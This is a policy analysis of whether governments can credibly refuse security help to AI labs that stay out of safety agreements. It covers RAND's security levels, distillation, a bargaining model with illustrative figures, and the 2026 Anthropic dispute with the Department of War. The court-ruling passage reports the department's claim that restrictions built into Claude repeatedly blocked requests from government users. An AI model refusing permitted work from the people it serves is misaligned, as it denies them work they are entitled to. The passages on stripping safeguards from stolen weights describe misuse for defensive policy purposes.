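# Can governments credibly refuse security help to AI labs that will not cooperate?

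## What governments can do to protect AI labs from theft

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American ones. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal from these companies, and few companies can hold off a determined state alone. Governments can offer them security help, such as classified threat warnings, counterintelligence, staff vetting, testing of defences and breach response. One idea for AI safety agreements is to give this help only to labs that join. Whether a government could actually refuse it to the others depends a good deal on what the help consists of and who would suffer from a theft.

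### Model weights and distillation

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and afterwards they hold most of what the lab paid for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, a thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. The computing power cost less than half a cent at the time for about 750 words of output, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

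A lab also loses control over how a stolen copy of its model is used. When the lab serves the model over the internet, it can watch for dangerous requests and cut off a customer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored and train away its safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copy.

Unreleased models may be the most tempting targets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece apparently from spring 2025, argued that stolen models would strengthen China's military and hackers. They could also speed up Chinese AI research and let Chinese developers get around US chip export controls.

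A rival can get part of this value without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The distiller sends many questions to the stronger model, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains its own model on the replies. It still needs computing power and engineers, and it ends up with an imitation, whereas a thief gets the original. To defend against distillation, a lab checks who its customers are, limits how much they can ask and looks for accounts that act in concert. David Feith's 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cited a White House statement from April of that year that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. US security agencies issued an advisory on the practice in September. In November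 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. A rival needs a spy or a break-in to get an unreleased model, and most of the state's help would apply to those threats.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. It then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the corresponding class of attacker.

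| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
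| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

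In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and two years later it was still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the labs. The requirements are designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft is meant to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, so it concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Current AI chips lack some of the protections it calls for.

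Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the labs' security has come, because the labs mostly publish commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to cover: activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. That is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. The researchers who devised RAND's scale reviewed the field in an essay for the Institute for Progress, apparently in 2025, and found weaker promises elsewhere. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures.

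The labs' documents suggest that they were preparing for criminals and insiders and leaving targeted operations by a major state for later. Their actual security may be better or worse than the documents suggest, and Bengio and colleagues report that it varies from lab to lab. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field most needs. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, lists protocols for auditing AI companies among the things the field still has to develop.

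### The kinds of help, and who can supply them

| Kind of help | What the state would do | Can a lab get it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Pass on profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and live alerts | In part; security firms sell some, but classified material comes only from the state |
| Counterintelligence | Investigate foreign agents and suspicious approaches to staff | No |
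| Vetting of staff | Check people against government records and grant clearances | In part, through interviews and background checks |
| Testing of defences | Stage mock attacks with the secret methods of its own agencies | In part; private firms test too, without those methods |
| Response to a breach | Trace the attacker and coordinate the investigation | Mostly |
| Secure sites and hardware | Share protective technology, build or pay for hardened data centres | In part, at great cost |
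| Deterrence | Threaten the state behind a theft with consequences | No |

The last column matters most for bargaining, because a government gains little leverage by withholding help that a lab can buy elsewhere. Labs can only partly buy threat intelligence, for example. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a centre in which agencies would link attack patterns to particular adversaries and warn labs of operations under way, and labs would report their own incidents. Even cooperative labs would not receive everything. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal how an agency obtained it.

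There is a similar gap in testing. A lab can hire an excellent private team to attack its systems, and SL3 already calls for one. The essay for IFP goes further and recommends quarterly live exercises by the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, using physical intrusion and unpublished software flaws. It also proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

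The main reason to involve governments at the upper security levels is that they know more about serious attacks. RAND's interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public. A defender who relies only on the public record will therefore prepare for the wrong attacks, while the agencies that track or carry out such operations know better. RAND concluded that reaching SL5 would probably take assistance from the national security community. For SL4, it asked for a security team with real experience of state attackers, which a rich lab can hire. Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Governments therefore seem to have strong leverage over labs at SL5 but much less at SL4.

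Even at SL5, experts are unsure how much of the work only a government can do. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier vetting scheme, with longer interviews and closer monitoring for people nearer the weights. They describe it as the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough. Labs may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or a new law. Some of RAND's interviewees thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Government agencies have also suffered severe breaches, so their involvement does not guarantee safety.

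Gekker and colleagues asked participants to rank what matters most for AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states came first, better information sharing second, and joint public and private investment sixth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about the items on testing and auditing, but less so about deterrence, which no company sells.

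### The threat in 2026

As of December 2025, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND did count one certain and one arguable case in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Feith, who testified after July 2026, described the theft of a frontier model as part of a hypothetical future crisis over Taiwan. The actual theft he described involved documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, who had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while secretly building a business in China. The absence of publicly confirmed weight thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the most serious operations rarely come to light.

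*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 witnesses gave the House select committee on China that warning, though others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. On 21 July, spying on AI labs became a theme of a House Intelligence Committee hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. In testimony reported in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away. The White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI, but it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence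 framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

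In that case, China would be after research, which is harder to protect than weights. Weights take up terabytes, so a lab can slow or detect an attempt to copy them out, but a mathematical method may fit in a few pages or in an employee's head. The draft SL5 standard lists research among the assets to protect, but for such secrets, vetting and counterintelligence probably matter more than isolated storage, and a lab depends most on the state for that kind of help.

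### Help as a reward for joining

The labs have asked for some of this help, so governments can use it as an inducement to cooperate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that OpenAI proposed voluntary partnerships with the government in 2025, and that Anthropic wanted stronger security protocols and faster clearances for AI staff.

Feith recommends a lasting "security compact" in which the government would provide classified intelligence, support with vetting and rapid coordination after an incident, and labs would in return meet serious standards for access, monitoring and response. He does not say what should happen to a lab that declines. For promising start-ups, he would begin with voluntary help and add stronger duties only once a company receives secrets or sensitive contracts.

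*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines something closer to a club, a partnership of companies and allied states led by the United States. The American national security community would guard the partnership's computing sites, networks and staff. Companies would negotiate terms before they joined and could leave at any time. According to the paper, such strict security would probably make it harder to recruit and keep researchers and would slow their work, so some labs might regard it as a burden.

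The government has other ways to induce labs to cooperate. The White House's August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that federal contracts, research funding and export controls give the government considerable leverage over companies that might stay out.

The stricter idea is to give security help only to labs that join, which none of these proposals would do. A holdout, meaning a lab that rejects the agreement or the government's terms, would have to face foreign spies with what it can buy or build itself. An agency could withhold clearances, briefings and mock attacks from holdouts, because it delivers them to one company at a time. But a threat to punish China for stealing from American labs covers members and holdouts alike, unless Washington announces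 that it excludes some of them. Even where an agency can choose whom to help, a holdout may doubt that the agency would refuse, since a stolen model would harm the government whichever lab had lost it.

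## The argument that the threat is empty, worked through with numbers

A government that threatens to leave a lab unprotected if it won't cooperate can carry out the threat only after the lab has refused. At that point, officials are only choosing whether the lab's models will be well or badly guarded. If theft by a rival state would do the country great harm, they will prefer to have the models well guarded. A lab that foresees this can turn down the agreement and still expect the help.

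No single author seems to have made this argument in full. Its parts come from work on bargaining in the 1950s, on economic policy in the 1970s and on AI security in the last few years. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, comes closest to the central premise. It suggests that the US government might provide or require strong security at several competing AI projects, because it wants to keep China from stealing model weights. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) points out that countries with good controls on their weapons help others secure theirs, since almost nobody gains from poorly secured ones. The United States and Russia worked together on this as the Soviet Union collapsed, although they had recently been enemies.

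### Threats, floods and the order of decisions

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two things that people call threats. Someone who says he will fight if attacked is only announcing what he would do anyway. But a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses. Schelling concluded that this second kind of threat works only if the person making it can arrange or display his incentives so that he would want to carry it out when the time came. A threat that meets this condition is called credible. Meeting it is hard because people struggle to bind themselves now to an act they will later prefer not to do, which is known as the commitment problem.

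Governments face the same problem when they make policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees there, even to protect existing houses, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Homeowners who expect a levee also have less reason to take precautions, a form of moral hazard.

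Kydland and Prescott showed that this result can occur even if the official who approves the levee weighs all its future consequences correctly. The problem is that people chose where to live earlier, based on what they expected the official to do, and nothing makes the official take account of that. The Nobel Prize committee described this insight as central to the work that won them the 2004 economics prize.

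An AI lab that refuses to join is in much the same position as the family that builds on the flood plain. The government's position is worse, though, because a foreign intelligence service, unlike a river, chooses its targets. If the government publicly refused to help one lab, the service would know where to look.

The bargaining between the government and a lab has three steps:

1. The government announces that it will give security help only to labs that join.
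2. The lab joins or refuses.
3. If the lab has refused, the government decides whether to help it after all.

Solving a game like this starts from the last step, because the lab's choice depends on what it expects to happen there. Seven quantities are enough to describe the game. The values in the right-hand column are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
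|---|---|---|
| D | The state's loss if a rival steals the lab's model | $100bn |
| d | The lab's own loss from the same theft | $20bn |
| c | The lab's cost of joining | $1bn |
| k | The state's cost of helping | $0.2bn |
| R | The state's future gain from having kept its threat | $5bn |
| x | How far help cuts the chance of theft | 20 percentage points |
| q | The probability, in the lab's view, that the threat is real | Varies |

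Suppose the lab has refused to cooperate. If the government helps anyway, it spends k on the help and loses credibility worth R, because other labs will take its next threat less seriously. If it withholds help, it avoids both losses, but the probability of a theft rises by x. This raises its expected loss by x × D, where D is the damage from a theft. The government therefore withholds help only if R + k is greater than x × D.

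The lab loses c if it joins. If it refuses, it goes unprotected with probability q, and an unprotected lab loses x × d more on average than a protected one. The lab therefore joins only if q × x × d is greater than c.

The government's promise to help labs that join is much easier to believe than its threat. Helping a lab that has joined costs k and saves the state x times D, so the government wants to keep its promise for the same reason it would not want to carry out the threat.

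### A worked example

If a lab with a leading model has a 30% chance of losing it to a rival state over the period in question, and government help would cut that to 10%, then x is 20 percentage points. Withholding help costs the government 20% of $100bn, or $20bn, and gains it $5.2bn. The government is $14.8bn better off if it helps, so it helps.

Yet the threat would have worked on a lab that believed it. Without help, the lab stands to lose an extra 20% of $20bn, or $4bn, four times the cost of joining. It would join if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the government would carry out the threat. A lab that knew all of the government's numbers would put that chance at zero, but labs have to guess how officials value a theft and how much they care about their reputation. That uncertainty may preserve some leverage, as it has in American threats to NATO allies. Kydland and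 Prescott's argument also allows for imperfect prediction, since it requires only that people have some idea of how officials will respond to events.

Changing the state's loss from $100bn to $10bn reverses the result. Withholding help then costs the government $2bn and still gains it $5.2bn, so the threat is credible. The lab still stands to lose $4bn, so it joins. If the other numbers stay the same, the threat is credible when the state's loss is below $26bn.

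The lab's losses and costs are just as uncertain. Brundage observes that a hack the public never hears about can damage national security without directly hurting the company's finances or reputation. If the lab's own loss were below $5bn, it would refuse even if it were certain that the government would abandon it. The cost of joining could also be well above $1bn, and in the example the threat stops working once it reaches $4bn. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described security as a tragedy of the commons: a measure that slows research by 10% may hurt a lab that adopts it alone, although the country would gain if every lab did. A holdout avoids the delay while its competitors accept it.

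The cost of the help, k, makes little difference when the help consists of briefings and mock attacks, but it matters more for something like government-owned data centres. If protecting the holdout cost $20bn, the government would save more by refusing than it would lose, so its threat to refuse would be more credible. But its promise to protect a lab that joined would be less credible, because it would have little reason to pay for the same protection there unless it put a high value on the lab's cooperation.

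### How much difference the help can make

The threat can be both credible and strong enough only if the help matters enough to the lab but not too much to the state. If the lab fully believes the threat (q = 1), it joins only if x, the reduction in the chance of theft, is greater than c/d, which is 5% in the example. The government withholds help only if x is less than (R + k)/D, which is 5.2%. Help that cut the chance of theft by 5.1 percentage points would meet both conditions. Going without it would add $1.02bn to the lab's expected loss, slightly more than the $1bn the lab would save by not joining. Withholding it would add $5.1bn to the government's expected loss, slightly less than the $5.2bn the government would gain.

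RAND's specialists disagreed so widely about what security measures achieve that nobody can design help to land within a range of a fifth of a percentage point. With a state loss of $10bn, the range is comfortably wide, from 5% to 52%.

A range exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which requires D/d to be less than (R + k)/c. That is, the ratio of the state's loss to the lab's loss has to be smaller than the ratio of what the state gains by refusing to what the lab gives up by joining. In the example, the two ratios are 5 and 5.2. If the state stood to lose six times as much as the lab, no amount of help would satisfy both conditions.

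A threat can be credible even if carrying it out hurts the government more than the lab, as long as the government gains enough from having kept its word. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, disproves the common belief that a threat must hurt its target more than the party making it, and Schelling had already noted that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one. At 5.1 percentage points, the government loses five times as much as the lab and still has reason to carry out the threat.

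Help is least likely to fall within that range at the highest levels of security, where labs depend most on the state. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert on the weights of a future model that could match people at most mental work. The expert thought that even after a private crash programme, China would probably be able to steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. If "probably" means more than 50%, that is a cut of at least 40 points. In the example, going without such protection would cost the lab $8bn on average and the state $40bn. The lab would have strong reason to want the help, but it could also be fairly sure of getting it without cooperating.

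### Whether it matters which lab is robbed

The argument assumes that a theft hurts the state whichever lab suffers it. Economists model this kind of situation using public goods, which benefit everyone, whoever pays for them. They usually assume that people's contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods for which they do not. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

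If several labs have models of about the same quality, secrecy is a weakest-link good, because a rival needs only one of the models and the other labs' precautions are wasted once the worst-guarded lab has lost its copy. Brundage thought in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. A lab counts only its own loss, so where the state's loss is five times as large, the lab will spend too little on security from the country's point of view. This holds even though Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, which might suggest that labs would mostly look after themselves.

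The pure weakest-link model somewhat overstates what the government loses by refusing, because the rival may also steal a model from a lab that has help. Suppose three labs have interchangeable models and independent risks of theft. Two have joined and face a 10% risk each, while the holdout faces 30%. The chance that at least one lab loses its model is about 43%, and it falls to 27% if the government helps the holdout too. Refusing adds 16 percentage points to the risk, compared with 20 when there was only one lab. That is still about three times the largest increase at which the threat would be credible.

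The premise is weaker when the labs' models differ. A rival that steals a model gains the difference between that model and the best one it already has or could soon build. The table gives some cases in which help is worth 20 points, the state gains $5.2bn by refusing it, and joining costs the lab $1bn. For models that rivals will soon match, each month of lead is assumed to be worth $5bn to the state.

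| The holdout's model | D | d | State's expected loss if it refuses | Lab's expected loss without help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead of rivals | $100bn | $20bn | $20bn | $4bn | Threat not credible |
| Eight months ahead | $40bn | $20bn | $8bn | $4bn | Threat not credible |
| Four months ahead | $20bn | $20bn | $4bn | $4bn | Threat works |
| Behind the leading labs | $10bn | $2bn | $2bn | $0.4bn | Credible, but the lab refuses |
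| Already published | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Credible, but the lab refuses |

A government can easily refuse help to a lab that trails the leaders, but such a lab also has less to lose. In the table its expected loss is $0.4bn, well below the cost of joining. The state would still bear some loss, because even a second-rate model can be dangerous in the wrong hands. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models safely. A government could probably accept that risk, but the labs that matter most to a safety agreement are the leading ones.

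Stealing a model is pointless once its lab has published the weights. The lab may still want protection for its research and unpublished models, but the government gains little leverage by offering to guard files that anyone can download. Running a stolen model can also take substantial hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends clusters of 64 or more AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The need for such hardware reduces a stolen model's value more for a small group of criminals than for a major state.

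The cases in the middle of the table may be closest to the present. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon a rival could match a closed model without stealing it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put that model, a leading Chinese one, about eight months behind. The choice of test seems to explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models* (2026) analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. On the table's assumption about what a month is worth, the threat is credible if the lower estimates are right but not if the higher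 ones are.

All these figures compare released models, so they understate the lead of a lab that is holding back a better one. A month's lead may also become more valuable. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, which it could put to work at once. He argues that even a few months' lead could then be militarily decisive.

Distillation weakens the premise that the state will always come to the rescue, because a rival that can distill a model gains less from stealing its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security agencies warned in September of attempts to capture models' reasoning as well as their answers. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do and expects attackers will still want the actual weights in some cases, but he also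 thinks many models are not worth guarding so closely. The premise seems right for a few models at any time, most of them unreleased, and doubtful for the rest.

### Ways a government could bind itself

A government that wants to use the threat on a leading lab has to change its own incentives before the lab decides. Slantchev lists three general ways to do this: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. In Schelling's example of the first two, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000.

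The government could do something similar by contract, promising the labs that join a large payment if it ever helps one that has not. In the worked example, the payment would have to exceed $14.8bn, and it is hard to imagine a legislature agreeing to that. Schelling also pointed out that the seller in such a bet can pay the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. Once a holdout has refused to join despite the threat, both it and the government want to be free of the contract. The member labs might accept a small payment to release them, especially if a theft from the holdout would also strengthen the members' own Chinese competitors.

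A statute would be harder to undo. Congress could forbid agencies to give classified warnings or other help to labs outside the agreement. Schelling thought that American negotiators gained strength when the law limited what they could concede and Congress could not change it in time. The same delay would help here, since Congress is unlikely to amend a law in the days after an agency discovers a break-in. But legislators would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies, and a holdout could count on the government to use it. The law would also have to take the strange step of barring the FBI from investigating foreign spies at certain American companies.

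Someone would also have to enforce the statute. The economist David Henderson suggests that the US Constitution, with independent judges to uphold it, is one answer to the general problem that Kydland and Prescott described. But judges act only when somebody brings a case, and neither the government nor the lab it was helping would bring one. Congress could give the member labs a right to sue, and they would have some reason to use it, because a competitor was getting the same help without meeting the conditions they had met.

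**Delegation** means handing the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling suggested an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who bears no responsibility for the damage. A new AI safety agency might fit this description if its success depended on how many labs joined. But the NSA, the FBI and the other security agencies control the help, and their job is to prevent thefts. A president could also overrule the new agency, and would take much of the blame for a disaster it had allowed.

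Reputation is the most natural source of a large R. A government that deals with several labs can say that it must be firm with one because the others are watching. If the $5bn in the example is what the government gains when one more lab takes its threats seriously, it would need four such labs just to offset the $20bn it loses by refusing. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and some will join without threats. Much of the gain may also go to a later administration, so the officials who take the risk may give it little weight.

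Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. Schelling pointed out that nobody can stake a reputation on an outcome that others cannot observe. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet set baseline amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and Schelling judged the plan implausible for that reason. Much of the help that matters most to AI labs is classified, so other labs would not know whether the NSA had warned a holdout about an attack, and they would have good reason to suspect that it had.

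A government's past conduct also affects whether people believe its threats. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) makes this point about flood victims. Because people have seen earlier bailouts, they may not believe an announcement that there will be none this time unless a binding rule backs it.

Schelling suggested two ways to handle threats that are too painful to carry out in full. The first was to divide them. Ending a country's foreign aid may hurt both sides so much that the recipient does not take the possibility seriously, but a small cut for each misuse of funds is believable, and a few such cuts may make the threat of further cuts believable too. Tiered support for AI labs would apply the same idea. The second was to leave something to chance, and the 1980 edition of his *The Strategy of Conflict* has a chapter on randomised promises and threats. In the worked example,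 a 26% chance of being refused help would be enough to make the lab join. If the lab stayed out anyway, this threat would cost the government about $3.8bn on average, compared with $14.8bn if refusal were certain. But if the draw went against the lab, officials would still be better off ignoring the result and helping.

It may be simpler for a government to withhold something other than security help. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only companies that accept oversight should be able to gather the huge numbers of advanced chips needed to train frontier models. Refusing chips to a holdout does not make its existing models easier to steal, and it may keep the lab from building anything more worth stealing. But a government that is racing China may not want to slow down one of its own best labs. Gekker and colleagues list regulatory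 relief and protection of intellectual property among the incentives that governments use in partnerships with companies, and a government could deny either to a holdout without making the lab more vulnerable to spies.

The American government may also have legal means to insist. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the act might let the government take over most of the computing power for frontier training, though experts dispute whether that would be feasible without Congress or the courts. Kydland and Prescott mention a simpler remedy for the flood plain, a law against building there. The equivalent for AI labs would be a security floor, a minimum level of protection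 that the law requires of every lab, including those that refuse to cooperate in other ways.

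## The United States and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected terms that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had demanded for military use of its models. The government cut the company out of military business, and in June it briefly restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models. Although the dispute was over military use rather than a safety agreement, it is the closest thing to a direct test of how a government treats a leading lab that refuses its demands.

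A government can stop buying from a lab that will not cooperate, stop using the lab's models, or stop protecting the lab. Buying and using usually go together, but an agency can use a model without buying it, for instance through an early-access programme.

| What the government withdraws | What the lab loses | What the state loses | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its custom | Revenue, including sales to contractors | One of several suppliers | Yes, by signing a new contract |
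| Its own use of the models | Influence, and some revenue | Whatever the next-best model cannot do | Yes, by restoring access |
| Its protection | Warnings, counterintelligence, help after a breach | The expected damage from a theft | Not once a thief has a copy |

The argument that the threat is empty concerns only protection. Most of what the public knows about the Anthropic dispute concerns custom and use.

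### The demand and the refusal

The military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th.

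The department said it was worried about reliability. According to the federal appeals court ruling in the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation then under way. Some defence officials concluded that they could not count on Anthropic in a crisis, which the company denied.

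The penalties began on the day of the deadline. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

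The government could impose this punishment with fairly little disruption to itself, because other companies sell frontier models and the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the department switched. Anthropic had more to lose. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the label, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, put a $200 million contract at risk. The company later gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

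The government's threat to stop doing business with Anthropic was therefore credible, and the government carried it out, but Anthropic still did not give way. Anthropic evidently objected very strongly to giving up the two prohibitions, or expected to win in court. A lab with equally strong objections to a safety agreement might refuse to join even if it believed that the state would leave it unprotected.

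### What the supply chain law covers

The government relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The case before the D.C. Circuit concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier of information technology after determining in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The law requires a risk that someone could sabotage or manipulate the product to spy on, disrupt or otherwise interfere with the systems that use it.

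The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and stop its contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. Hegseth could use these purchasing powers to decide what his department and its contractors bought, but the law gave him no authority to decide whether the FBI should investigate a foreign agent at Anthropic.

On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. They could call the harm contained because it fell on Anthropic, but the harm from a theft would spread much further.

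### The NSA and Mythos Preview

By then Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and that parts of the government badly wanted. The company considered it too dangerous to release generally and gave it to about 40 organisations, many of them through its Project Glasswing programme. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was among the users, although the NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. One of the sources said that others in the department were using the model too.

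Civilian agencies had mixed access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, did not have the model. But Anthropic had briefed CISA on its capabilities, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. Anthropic therefore held out on the terms of military use while cooperating on testing and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. A lab that refused a safety agreement might also refuse to allow testing or share such information, and officials would then know less about what they were being asked to protect.

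The White House was meanwhile negotiating for wider access. Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. That concession is close to the premise of the whole argument.

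In May government lawyers defended the designation in court while the administration was still working out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, because an agency can use Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses, as most organisations with the model did, without depending on it in combat, where the department feared that Anthropic might interfere. It is unclear how the NSA was using it.

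Still, the government had trouble keeping up a punishment that also hurt the government itself. Within about six weeks of the order to remove Anthropic's products, at least one of the department's agencies was using a new one. The government would presumably face similar pressure to end a refusal to protect the company as its models became more valuable. But officials notice immediately when they lose a useful tool, whereas a missing threat briefing may have no visible effect for years. Intelligence agencies could therefore let protection lapse without complaints from inside the government.

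### The June export controls

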